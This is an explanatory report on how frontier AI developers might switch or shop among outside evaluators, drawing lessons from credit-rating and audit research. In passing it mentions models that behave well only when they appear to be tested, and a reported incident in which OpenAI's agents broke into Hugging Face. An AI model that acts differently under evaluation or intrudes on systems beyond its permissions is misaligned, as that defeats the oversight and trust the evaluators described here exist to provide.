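# Assessor switching and opinion shopping by frontier AI developers

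## What assessor switching means and who tests frontier AI models

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of them invite outside organizations to test a model around the time of its release, and each developer usually chooses those organizations itself. These outsiders are evaluators, meaning people who examine an AI model or its developer's safety practices without working for the developer. "Assessor" is a broader term that also covers the accountants who audit a company's books and the agencies that rate its bonds.

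Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model can help an unskilled person break into a hospital's computers. The developer disagrees with the method, adds some safeguards and releases the model. Six months later, the developer has another model ready and decides for itself whether to have the same evaluator test it, a different one, or nobody. The question is whether developers use this freedom to avoid evaluators who report unwelcome findings, and what an outsider could see if they did.

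### Switching, shopping and catering

An adverse finding is a conclusion, published or privately reported, that the assessed party would rather not have. Assessor switching means replacing an assessor or not engaging it again, whatever the reason. Opinion shopping means choosing or replacing assessors, or selectively publishing their findings, to get a more favorable opinion. A developer that changes evaluators because the old one closed down is switching assessors but not opinion shopping. Opinion shopping can also happen without a switch, as when a developer commissions two reports and publishes only the more favorable one. The equivalent in bond markets is rating shopping, in which a company or bank issuing a bond gets several ratings or previews and uses the best.

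Catering occurs when an assessor softens its judgment to win or keep a client, even if the client hasn't asked it to. It is hard to detect, because a developer whose evaluators all cater has no reason to replace them. A long, friendly relationship with one evaluator could therefore mean either that the developer tolerates criticism or that it receives little.

Both problems arise because the party being assessed selects and pays the assessor, an arrangement finance researchers call issuer-pays. The client has influence over the assessor because the assessor would lose future profit or other benefits, known as the quasi-rent, if the client left.

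A switch alone proves nothing about motive. Evaluators specialize, so a company may reasonably use one to test for biological weapons risks and another to test for hacking. Small evaluators run out of staff and turn work down. Tests stop being useful once every new model gets full marks. The evaluator may have left because of disagreements over access or terms it would not sign. Or its work may have been poor, in which case a careful client ought to replace it. In company auditing, the European Union even requires listed companies to change audit firms after a set number of years, because regulators distrust very long relationships.

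An example with invented numbers shows how much one case can reveal. Suppose that one developer in five shops for opinions, that a shopper drops an evaluator 60% of the time after an adverse finding, and that any other developer drops a given evaluator 30% of the time between models, for the ordinary reasons above. An observer who sees an evaluator disappear after a bad report should then raise the probability that this developer shops from 20% to 33% (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, against 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24), which is meaningful evidence but far from proof. The result depends heavily on the 30% rate of ordinary turnover. If that rate were 5%, the same disappearance would raise the probability to 75%. The ordinary rate is hard to estimate with only a handful of frontier developers and perhaps a dozen regular evaluators, and observers can't learn it by looking only at suspicious departures.

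### Four points at which a developer can shop

A developer can shop for a favorable opinion at four points in a single engagement: when it chooses the assessor, when it previews the assessor's view, when it decides what to publish, and when it decides whether to renew.

Developers choose an assessor before there are any findings, so opinion shopping leaves the least trace at this stage. A developer can favor an evaluator whose methods it expects to be lenient, or one that specializes in a subject where the model is unlikely to do badly. It can also keep a demanding evaluator and narrow the scope of the evaluation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favorable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The report misleads them even though nothing in it is false. Desai is more concerned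 if the same firm helped design the controls under review.

Previewing means learning the assessor's view before committing to it. An AI evaluator often works on an unreleased model, using access that the developer grants, and may show the developer a draft. This is useful because the developer can correct factual errors and remove details that would help an attacker. But it also gives the developer time to argue with the evaluator in private. Desai imagines an evaluator who identifies a serious security vulnerability in a frontier model, after which the developer disputes the finding or pushes to narrow its scope. If the evaluator gives way, the public record will contain a mild report and no sign of the dispute.

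Publication matters because the developer usually writes the document that most people read, the system card. It comes out with a model, describes how the model was tested and often names the outside evaluators. The developer can reproduce an evaluator's summary, paraphrase it or leave it out. If the evaluator's contract does not let it publish on its own, a reader who notices a familiar evaluator missing from the card cannot tell whether it never tested the model or the developer left out its results. There is again a legitimate reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model helps with pathogens is itself dangerous.

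Switching in the strict sense happens at renewal. The prospect of renewal also affects the earlier stages, because an evaluator that hopes to test the next model has that in mind while negotiating over the current draft. What the evaluator stands to lose, its quasi-rent, depends on how it is funded. A commercial firm loses the profit on future fees. A nonprofit that accepts no fee still loses early access to unreleased models, the research data that comes with access, and some of its standing as a group that developers let in. Refusing payment therefore shrinks the quasi-rent a good deal, but probably not to zero.

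### Who does the testing

*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with third-party evaluators in autumn 2026, amid questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. The field consists of charities, startups, one very large consultancy and two government bodies.

| Evaluator | Legal form | Main work |
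|---|---|---|
| METR | US nonprofit | Measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can finish alone; reviews developers' risk claims; investigates incidents |
| Transluce | US nonprofit | Builds tools that search for unexpected model behavior |
| SecureBio | US nonprofit | Tests whether models give dangerous help with biology |
| Apollo Research | Company; began in 2023 as a nonprofit project | Tests whether models deceive or pursue hidden aims |
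| Irregular | Company with venture capital | Tests models' hacking ability and the defenses around them |
| Goodfire | Company with venture capital | Studies the internal activity of models |
| Accenture | Publicly traded consulting group | Technology consulting and advice on controls |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a UK government department | Tests models for security risks and studies safeguards |
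| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Part of a US Commerce Department agency | Tests models, mainly for national security risks |

Some of this work tests only the model, including what it can do and how it behaves when nothing indicates that it is being watched. Other work examines the company, such as whether its monitoring would catch an AI agent that misbehaves. That requires extensive access, and a few developers have accepted embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with access to internal systems. When an evaluator has deeper access, fewer organizations could replace it, and it loses more when the access ends.

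An assessor's legal form is a poor guide to who pays for its tests, since a nonprofit can charge and a company can test for free. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs. The two government institutes are publicly funded, so a developer cannot cut their budgets, though it may still be able to refuse a voluntary test. Firms such as the defense and technology contractor Booz Allen evaluate AI systems for paying clients. Firms can also have other financial ties to developers. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's 2025 funding round, and Accenture has business partnerships with both OpenAI and Anthropic that are unrelated to testing.

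Critics object to personal and professional ties as well as financial ones. Curi found that some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing safety groups as too close to the top AI companies. METR has received most of this criticism. It investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to judging what models can do. This seems right, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

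The complaint also makes a switch harder to interpret. A developer that wanted to be rid of a critical evaluator could now point to that evaluator's social ties and present the replacement as a gain in independence, which it might be. To tell whether it is, an outsider would need to compare what the old and new evaluators are allowed to see and publish.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

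Until autumn 2026, most outside testing in the United States depended on separate arrangements between a developer and its evaluators. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). December reports list SpaceX, which had bought xAI, in xAI's place.

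*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of the accord, which is about a page long. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its makers intend), including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess whether they work. An independent committee of the board of directors should oversee all of this, receive reports from the internal and external auditors, and make sure the company fixes the problems they find. The committee's listed duties do not include appointing or dismissing the external auditor, so a company's managers could apparently keep that power.

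The accord is not legally binding and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets it as the formal adoption of industry self-regulation, with a vague mention of possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

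The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, with no deadline for the auditors to finish.

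A company has four weeks to hire an auditor, and the deadline is a month before it must have the standards that the auditor would presumably check. It will therefore choose its assessor before either side knows what those standards are, which leaves plenty of room to settle the scope afterwards. The description of the job has also changed. In September, the outsider was to assess whether a company's controls work. According to a December White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". A company could defend hiring an accounting or cybersecurity firm, since these already do work close to checking controls, or a group like METR or Apollo Research, whose work is closer to monitoring model safety.

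Desai's main objection is that the accord does not define who qualifies to conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigor. As her article discloses, she is the chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. A rule requiring accreditation would send work to firms like hers and might shut out small nonprofits. Still, the gap she describes is real. The reported terms do not make clear whether a consultancy that has a large sales partnership with a developer counts as independent of it.

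Desai's remedies are minimum qualifications for assessors, open methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of the assessors' quality. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, already covers part of this by setting minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. Measures like these mostly affect the first choice of assessor and the written report. Desai also wants assessors to be free from pressure to soften their conclusions, but a developer could satisfy all four of her remedies, receive a damaging report in mid-2027, and hire a different assessor for its next model.

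## Collecting several opinions and publishing the best one

Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, from AAA downwards. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issue most of the grades. A bank that wants a good grade for a new bond can send the documents to two or three agencies. Each gives an indicative rating, a preliminary grade that only the bank sees. The bank compares these ratings, may argue with the agencies or change the bond a little, and then pays for the grade it likes best. The other ratings stay unpublished, so investors can't tell that other agencies assessed the bond.

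Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies usually earned nothing from a rating that the issuer chose not to publish, according to a US market regulator's report quoted in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010). The paper also quotes Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, who acknowledged that there was a lot of rating shopping: "What the market doesn't know is who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired".

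An AI developer could follow the same steps by letting three evaluators examine an unreleased model and naming only one in the system card. The evaluators would have to answer the same question, however, and SecureBio's assessment of pathogen risk can't replace Irregular's assessment of hacking risk. The external auditors that companies have pledged to hire under the White House accord are more like rating agencies. Several firms could judge whether the same controls work, and the developer would get a preview of their opinions by talking to them before hiring one.

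### Why the best honest opinion is too favorable

Shopping inflates published opinions even if every assessor is honest and competent. Suppose each assessor's opinion equals the truth plus an error, and the errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution with mean zero. Any single opinion is then right on average, but the higher of two overstates the truth by half the gap between them on average, or about 0.56 standard deviations of the error. The best of three overstates it by 0.85 and the best of ten by 1.54, so each extra opinion adds less than the one before.

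The main result of an AI evaluation is often whether the evaluator found a dangerous capability or a broken safeguard. If a developer uses three evaluators, each of whom misses a real problem 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three find it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. At least one therefore misses it about 66% of the time, and the developer can then publish a clean report that accurately reflects what that evaluator found.

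A clean report is weaker evidence of safety if the developer consulted several evaluators and published only the best result. Suppose that 20% of models have a serious problem, and that each evaluator independently misses 30% of these problems and never raises a false alarm. If the developer consulted only one evaluator, a clean report lowers the probability of a problem from 20% to 7%. If it consulted three and would have published any clean report it got, that report lowers the probability only to 14%. Three published clean reports would lower it to less than 1%. Readers could allow for the selection if they knew how many opinions the developer had collected, but they usually don't.

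Assessors' errors are rarely independent. Assessors may use the same public test questions, hire from the same small community and run out of time in the same way. A model that behaves well whenever it appears to be under test could fool all of them. If the errors of any two assessors have a correlation of ρ, the overstatement is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. The table shows how the two examples change as the correlation rises. For the missed problem, a correlation of 0.5 means that all three assessors succeed or fail together half the time and err independently otherwise.

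| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of two overstates by (standard deviations) | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Best of three overstates by (standard deviations) | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0 |
| At least one of three misses the problem | 66% | 48% | 30% |
| All three miss the problem | 3% | 16% | 30% |

Correlation therefore makes shopping less effective, but it also makes honest second opinions less useful. At a correlation of 0.5, a developer that published all three reports would still have a 16% chance of giving the public three clean reports on a dangerous model.

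### Who is fooled, and when

The arithmetic doesn't explain why anyone believes a published rating that the issuer picked. Three economic models explain this differently, and what would stop opinion shopping depends on which is right.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, assumed that agencies report their honest estimates and that investors don't account for issuers publishing only the best ones. The issuer's gain from shopping then depends on how much the agencies disagree. For a simple bond, they all reach nearly the same grade, so asking a second agency gains the issuer almost nothing. As securities become more complex, the estimates spread out and the highest of several is further above the true value. Published ratings can therefore become inflated during a period of financial innovation even though no agency has lowered its standards. AI evaluation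 seems closer to the case of complex securities, since evaluators still disagree about how to measure many of the risks.

Bolton and colleagues let investors differ in how they interpret reports. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and an agency receives a signal of known accuracy about which it is. The issuer sees the proposed report before deciding whether to buy it. Sophisticated investors understand everyone's incentives and treat a missing report as a bad sign. Trusting investors take a published report at face value and keep their original beliefs if there is none. A pension fund manager whose pay barely depends on the fund's returns might be a trusting investor.

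Suppose agencies are honest and 70% accurate. A bad investment then gets a good report 30% of the time if there is one agency, and at least one good report 51% of the time if there are two. When the two agencies disagree, their reports cancel out, and an investor who saw both would be back at even odds. But the issuer buys only the good report, so trusting investors buy more of the bond than they would if they had seen both. This is why, in the paper's model, the market works better with one agency than with two under a broad range of conditions, even though the second agency produces extra information. In a two-period version of the model, where an agency's reputation depends on its own conduct, one agency is always better.

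Bolton and colleagues assume enough trusting investors that some shopping always occurs, so their model can't show how common it is. The rating agencies in the model can also inflate ratings on purpose when the fee is worth more than their reputation, which is a separate problem from shopping. Still, their result is a reason for caution about the popular idea in AI policy that a larger market of evaluators will produce better oversight. If developers can keep unfavorable reports private, new evaluators also give them more chances to get a favorable one.

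The bond market offers some support. Becker and Milbourn used Fitch's growth, after decades in which Moody's and S&P had dominated, to study competition among rating agencies. According to Benmelech and Dlugosz's summary, they found that ratings became friendlier to issuers and less informative.

*Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) assumes that everyone is rational, including investors, rather than that some investors are trusting. It also assumes that both agencies are honest. In this model, bias depends on whether investors can see which agencies the issuer has contacted.

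Suppose first that investors can see which agencies an issuer has consulted. If the issuer consults two and publishes one high rating, investors assume the other is low, because the issuer would have published a high one. Hiding a rating gains the issuer nothing, so it may as well publish both. Economists call this unraveling. It needs no rule that forces issuers to publish their ratings, as long as investors know which agencies they consulted.

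If an issuer's contacts with rating agencies are secret, a missing second rating could mean that the rating was low or that the issuer never asked for one. In the paper's example, a project costs 1 and pays 2 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. It has a 40% chance of being good, and each agency is right 90% of the time. One high rating raises that chance to 86%, so the project is worth about 1.71. If a second agency then gives a low rating, the chance falls back to 40% and the project is worth only 0.80, so it should not be built. But the issuer can hide the low rating, publish the high one and sell the project at a profit.

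Investors expect this and pay less. In one version of the example, an issuer with a high first rating secretly consults the second agency 68% of the time. Investors who see a lone high rating should put the chance of a hidden low one at about 31%, and will pay about 1.43. That is still more than the project costs, so issuers go ahead with bad projects as well as good ones. A project with a lone high rating fails 29% of the time, compared with 14% if the issuer had asked only one agency and 2% if both agencies publish high ratings.

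Rational investors break even on average in this model, but bad projects still get funded. Issuers lose too, because one that stopped after a single high rating can't prove that it stopped and has to sell at a discount. An AI developer that consulted exactly one evaluator and published the whole report would be in the same position. Agencies gain from secrecy because issuers will pay more for an opinion they can withhold. Sangiorgi and Spatt found that an agency that can choose therefore has a reason to keep its contacts with issuers secret.

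Unraveling is the doubtful step for AI evaluation. Sangiorgi and Spatt acknowledge that it breaks down if disclosure is costly or if investors are unsure for some other reason whether the issuer has anything to disclose. A developer can have a good reason to withhold a result about pathogens, so an observer who knew that a biology evaluator had tested a model, and saw no result, would have grounds for suspicion but wouldn't have to assume the worst. Making contacts with evaluators visible would probably work better for findings about a company's internal controls, where the case for secrecy is weaker. It would probably work best if a developer could publish a one-line conclusion without the dangerous details.

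### Evidence from bonds

Researchers usually can't see the ratings that issuers rejected, so they look for evidence of shopping in how bonds later perform. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that shopping is a form of selection. A bond with one published rating should therefore do worse on average than its grade implies, because its issuer may have received lower ratings that were never published.

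Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *Credit Rating Crisis*, tested this on 30,499 securities that banks had packaged into 534 larger investments issued between 2005 and 2007. Most of the securities were tranches, which are slices of a pool of mortgages or other loans, with the safest slice paid first. Benmelech and Dlugosz compared each tranche's rating at issue with its rating in January 2008, when the housing market was collapsing.

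After adjustment for the year of issue and the type of security, the results are consistent with the shopping theory. A tranche with one rating was 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than one with three, and its downgrades were deeper. Tranches with two ratings did about as well as those with three. Without the adjustment, the pattern is reversed, with agencies having downgraded 12.8% of tranches with one rating, 16.2% of those with two and 21.8% of those with three. The adjustment is needed because the most complicated securities may also have needed the most ratings.

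Among tranches that started at AAA, the gap was larger, at 13.8 points, but it fell to 7.7 points and was no longer statistically significant in an otherwise similar calculation comparing tranches with one rating against those with two. The evidence for shopping also depends on the adjustments, which reverse the raw pattern, and an unmeasured difference between securities might reverse it again.

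Of the 1,836 tranches with a single rating, S&P had rated 1,280, and those were the most likely to be downgraded. Its model for investments backed by corporate debt then assumed that defaults in one industry were unrelated to defaults in another, which industry analysts had already criticized as lenient. In December 2005 S&P updated its criteria and put tranches from 18 deals under review, 14 of which had ratings from S&P alone. An issuer that could read S&P's published method didn't need a preview of the rating to know which agency to choose. AI evaluators who publish their methods, as good scientists should, let developers choose an evaluator in the same way.

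Shopping can't have caused most of the crisis, as Benmelech and Dlugosz make clear. Only about 6% of the securities had a single rating. S&P and Moody's gave the same grade to 16,806 of the 23,839 tranches that both had rated. Based on the differences reported in the paper, always choosing the higher of the two grades would have raised the average by less than half a notch, where a notch is one step on the rating scale. Yet the mortgage securities and similar products that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008 fell by about five notches on average. The half-notch figure may be too low, because it includes only ratings that issuers chose to publish. But most of the damage probably came from the agencies all underestimating how far house prices across the country could fall together, so three published opinions would have given little protection.

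In *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market* (2010), He, Qian and Strahan studied mortgage securities without government backing from 2000 to 2006. They found that agencies rated a larger share of each deal AAA if the seller was large. When the market fell, prices of securities from large sellers dropped more than those from smaller sellers, and the difference was concentrated in securities issued between 2004 and 2006. In *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2012), they found that buyers had demanded higher yields from large sellers during the boom, so at least some buyers suspected that the ratings were generous.

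Size could matter because large sellers shop more effectively, but the result fits agencies catering to them at least as well. Agencies had a lot to lose by offending their biggest clients. Bolton and colleagues cite the regulator's finding that 12 banks arranged 80% of the business in a sample of subprime mortgage deals. They also cite a study by Faltin-Traeger, which found that repeat issuers were more likely to stay with an agency that had given them a favorable rating early on. Agencies could also lose business by being strict. According to a newspaper report quoted by Sangiorgi and Spatt, Moody's share of commercial mortgage deals fell from 75% to 25% after it raised its standards. AI developers are an even more concentrated group of clients.

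Ordinary corporate bonds are a harder test, because they are simpler and people in the industry thought ratings shopping for them was rare. Kronlund (2020), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, estimated how much more generous each agency tended to be towards each company than other agencies were. New bonds were more likely to be rated by an agency that was generous to the company issuing them, especially if they had only one rating. The pattern was strongest among complex bonds, as the theory predicts. Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to be downgraded and to default, but investors allowed for the bias. This fits Sangiorgi and Spatt's assumption that buyers are rational better than the assumption that buyers trust the ratings.

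Kronlund also found that issuers often delayed a less favorable rating until after they had sold the bond. Because the rating is eventually published, anyone who later counts the ratings will find none missing. The AI equivalent would be a critical evaluation published some weeks after a model's release, when customers have already built the model into their products. Testing takes time, so one late evaluation is weak evidence of deliberate delay. The evidence would be stronger if a developer's favorable evaluations regularly came out with the model and its unfavorable ones afterwards.

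Some studies point the other way. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), whom Sangiorgi and Spatt cite against their own theory, found that investments in pooled debt with more ratings paid lower yields but defaulted more often. Investors were apparently wrong to find the extra ratings reassuring. In *Tiebreaker*, Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009) found that a third rating on a corporate bond mattered mainly when Moody's and S&P put the bond on opposite sides of the line between investment-grade and riskier bonds. Regulations treat the two groups differently, and a third agency can settle which one the bond belongs to. The issuer still wants a favorable rating, but its benefit comes from the regulations, and the third rating added little information about default.

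An issuer that publishes several ratings may still have shopped for them. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, secrecy makes issuers buy too many opinions, and they publish them all if they are all favorable. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, concluded in 2004 that shopping was not a significant problem because pooled-debt investments commonly had two ratings. That conclusion seems too optimistic in light of what came later. Similarly, a system card that names four evaluators doesn't show that the developer asked only four.

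On balance, the finance research shows that opinion shopping happens and usually biases any one rating modestly. It can't be used to estimate how often AI developers do it. Bond researchers could check ratings against later defaults across thousands of bonds. AI assessments are harder to check because a developer releases only a few important models a year, and a model with a dangerous flaw may never cause a visible incident.

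### Private testing on an AI leaderboard

The closest case in AI that has been measured concerns how much people like a model's answers, which has little to do with safety. On the website Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The operators, a group that started at the University of California, Berkeley, turn the votes into ratings like those used in chess. A high ranking became valuable publicity for a new model.

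Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed about two million of these contests and found that the operators had let some developers test many unreleased variants privately, choose which one to list, and keep the other scores hidden. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The developer varies the product and keeps the same assessor, but choosing the best of several scores biases the published score upward, as it does in rating shopping.

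"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a simulation in which choosing the best of ten variants raised the top score by about 100 points, enough for a model to win 64% of matchups that would otherwise be even. It also reports that identical copies of one model, submitted under different names, received different scores. Some of its authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. That is a reason to read the paper carefully, but it doesn't easily explain why identical copies scored differently.

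The operators replied that they had published their pre-release testing policy in March 2024, that any developer could use such testing, and that they listed only publicly available models. They also said that the simulation treated real differences in quality as luck.

Both sides have a point. Suppose that luck adds a normally distributed error to each variant's score, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 27 identical variants would then score about 20 points too high on average, so a gain of 100 points must come mostly from real differences between the variants. If the developer releases the winner, users get the better model and its higher rank is justified. The 20 points of luck should also fade as new votes come in after the release.

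The defense fails if the developer lists one variant and releases another. Meta announced Llama 4 with the score of an experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked second on the leaderboard. When the leaderboard's operators added the version that people could download, it ranked far lower. The operators said that Meta's interpretation of their policy did not match what they expected of developers, and they tightened the rules.

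After the paper, the operators began to mark a heavily pretested model's score as provisional until it had collected enough new votes. This deals with the luck, but the operators still decide how many hidden variants to allow. In 2025 they turned the project into a company, raised $100 million from investors and began selling evaluations to customers that include model developers. Like the rating agencies, LMArena now earns money from some of the companies it ranks.

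## Replacing the auditor after a bad opinion

A company usually keeps one auditor for years. An audit takes months of work inside the company, so it can't easily have three firms audit the same year's accounts, the way a bank can ask three rating agencies to grade the same bond within weeks. If the company wants a more favorable opinion, it has to persuade its auditor or hire another. AI developers have promised under the White House accord to hire external auditors, and each developer will presumably decide every year whether to keep its auditor. The research on replacing auditors is therefore more directly relevant to them than the research on bond ratings.

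### Opinions that companies want to avoid

Auditors give a clean (or "unqualified") opinion when they think the accounts fairly represent the company's finances. A qualified opinion means the accounts are fair except for a particular item, which the auditor disputes or could not check. A going-concern opinion warns of substantial doubt about whether the company can stay in business over the following year. An adverse opinion on internal controls means the company's own checks are weak enough that a serious error could get into the accounts unnoticed, even if none has. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, made auditors report publicly on these controls.

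Most audit opinions are clean. In *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, Lennox (2002) collected 19,273 opinions on US companies' accounts from 1996 to 1998 and classed about 7% as "modified", his term for unfavorable. Nearly nine in ten of those were going-concern warnings.

Managers have good reason to fear a bad opinion, which can lower the share price, make it harder to raise money, and reduce their pay or even get them fired. They may also think the auditor is wrong. A going-concern warning frightens lenders, so a company that would otherwise have survived could fail partly because of it. A manager who replaces the auditor to avoid an unjustified warning is still shopping for a favorable opinion, but investors may be no worse off.

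### Why early studies thought shopping failed

Early research examined whether companies change auditors more often after a bad opinion, and whether the new auditor is more lenient. In a random sample of companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Chow and Rice (1982) found that companies switched more often after a qualified opinion. But the companies did not systematically move to audit firms that gave fewer qualified opinions, and limited evidence suggested that they were no more likely to get a clean opinion afterwards. *A note on audit qualifications and switches* (1992) reports that Hong Kong companies also switched more often after qualified opinions from 1981 to 1988, but had little prospect of getting a clean report by doing so. *Evidence on opinion shopping from audit opinion conservatism* (Krishnan and Stephens, 1995) also found no improvement in the opinions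 of US companies that switched.

The natural conclusion, that companies tried to shop for opinions and failed, depends on comparing the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first one, and a company's finances can change a lot between the two.

Suppose 100 companies had clean opinions last year and have since run into trouble. If they keep their auditors, 60 will get a bad opinion this year. If they all switch to more lenient auditors, 35 will. Switching would spare 25 companies a bad opinion, but a researcher who compares the two years would see bad opinions rise from 0 to 35, and switching would seem to have made matters worse. The comparison can also err in the other direction. Some companies recover within a year of a bad opinion, and new auditors who correctly give them clean opinions will look lenient.

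The useful comparison is between the new auditor's opinion and the one the old auditor would have given in the same year, which nobody observes. The best available substitute comes from similar companies that kept their auditors, but the early comparisons left those companies out.

### Lennox's "what if" method

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, estimated the missing opinion with a two-stage statistical model. Most later studies of opinion shopping by audit clients use some version of that model.

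The first stage predicts the chance of an unfavorable opinion:

Pr(M = 1) = Φ(γ₀ + γ₁L + γ₂X + γ₃D + γ₄DL + γ₅DX)

M is 1 if the company gets an unfavorable opinion this year, and L is 1 if it got one last year. X stands for measures of the company's condition, such as profits, debts and size. D is 1 if the company has dismissed its auditor and hired a new one, and 0 if it has kept the old one. Φ is a standard function that turns any score into a probability. The terms containing D let new auditors judge differently from established ones, both in general (γ₃) and in how they react to last year's opinion (γ₄) or the company's finances (γ₅).

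After estimating the γ values from thousands of companies, a researcher can calculate two probabilities for each company, whether or not it actually switched auditors. Setting D to 0 gives P₀, the probability of a bad opinion if the company stays with its auditor. Setting D to 1 gives P₁, the probability if it switches.

The second stage tests whether the difference between them predicts the company's choice:

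Pr(D = 1) = Φ(θ₀ + θ₁(P₀ − P₁) + θ₂Z)

Z stands for other influences on auditor changes, such as rapid growth. If companies shop successfully for opinions, θ₁ should be positive, because those that would gain most from a new auditor should be the most likely to hire one.

A hypothetical company has a 60% chance of a bad opinion if it keeps its auditor and a 35% chance if it switches. The difference, P₀ − P₁, is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25, so if the company shops for opinions, it would be inclined to switch. If the probabilities were reversed, the difference would be −0.25 and it would be inclined to stay, so keeping an auditor can also be opinion shopping. One switch proves little about motive, so the test checks for a tendency across the whole sample.

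Lennox applied the method to British companies from 1988 to 1994. The difference between the two probabilities was a highly significant predictor of which companies switched auditors, and companies would have received unfavorable opinions more often if they had made the opposite choice. When he left out the companies that had kept their auditors, the evidence of shopping disappeared, which supports his explanation of why earlier researchers had missed it.

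New auditors may also miss problems because they don't yet know the company. In an earlier working paper on British companies, *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure* (1998), Lennox found that managers switched auditors to avoid qualified reports, and that switching itself made reports less accurate because the new auditors knew less than the established ones they replaced. A developer could likewise benefit from replacing an embedded evaluator with an equally strict newcomer, who would need months to learn where the company's systems are weak.

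### How large the effect was in the United States

British companies didn't have to notify the stock exchange when they changed auditors, whereas US companies had to disclose auditor changes and recent disagreements with their auditors in public filings. This may have made opinion shopping harder in the US, which could explain why the earlier American results differed from Lennox's. He tested this in the 2002 paper by applying his method to 18,445 cases in which a US company kept its auditor and 828 (4.3%) in which the company dismissed its auditor.

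He found opinion shopping there too. The estimate of θ₁ was 1.77, more than six standard errors above zero. For a company with an ordinary 4.3% chance of dismissing its auditor, a 25-point difference like the one in the invented case would more than double that chance, to about 10%. But about nine in ten such companies would still keep an auditor who was much more likely to give them a bad opinion.

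Lennox's estimates also show which companies could gain from a switch. The probabilities below follow from them, for four hypothetical companies.

| Opinion last year | Chance of an unfavorable opinion if it stays | Chance if it switches |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5% | 7% |
| Clean | 20% | 25% |
| Unfavorable | 60% | 33% |
| Unfavorable | 80% | 56% |

New auditors were slightly harsher than established ones on companies with a clean record and much more lenient on those with a recent bad opinion. Lennox attributed 142 of the 828 dismissals (17%) to opinion shopping. Switching reduced the chance of a bad opinion by an average of 18 percentage points in those cases and raised it by nearly 2 points in the other 686. Across all 828, the chance fell by an average of less than 2 points, which is easy to miss.

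The 17% figure needs careful interpretation, though. Lennox counted a dismissal as shopping whenever the predicted chance of a bad opinion was lower with a new auditor. New and old auditors didn't differ significantly in how they weighed the financial measures, so he left out the DX terms when he calculated P₀ and P₁. As a result, last year's opinion alone determines whether a switch lowers that chance, as the table suggests. The 142 dismissals are therefore those by companies that had received an unfavorable opinion the year before. They include any of those companies that left for a lower fee, and they exclude any company with a clean record that switched because it expected its first bad opinion.

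A rough correction assumes that roughly 1,300 companies had unfavorable opinions the year before, about as many as in the sample. About 11% of them then dismissed their auditors, compared with about 4% of the rest. At the 4% rate, about 50 of the 142 would have done so anyway, which leaves about 90 extra dismissals, or 11% of all dismissals. Even that may be too high, because small and distressed companies change auditors more often for other reasons too.

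### Late dismissals and dissenting directors

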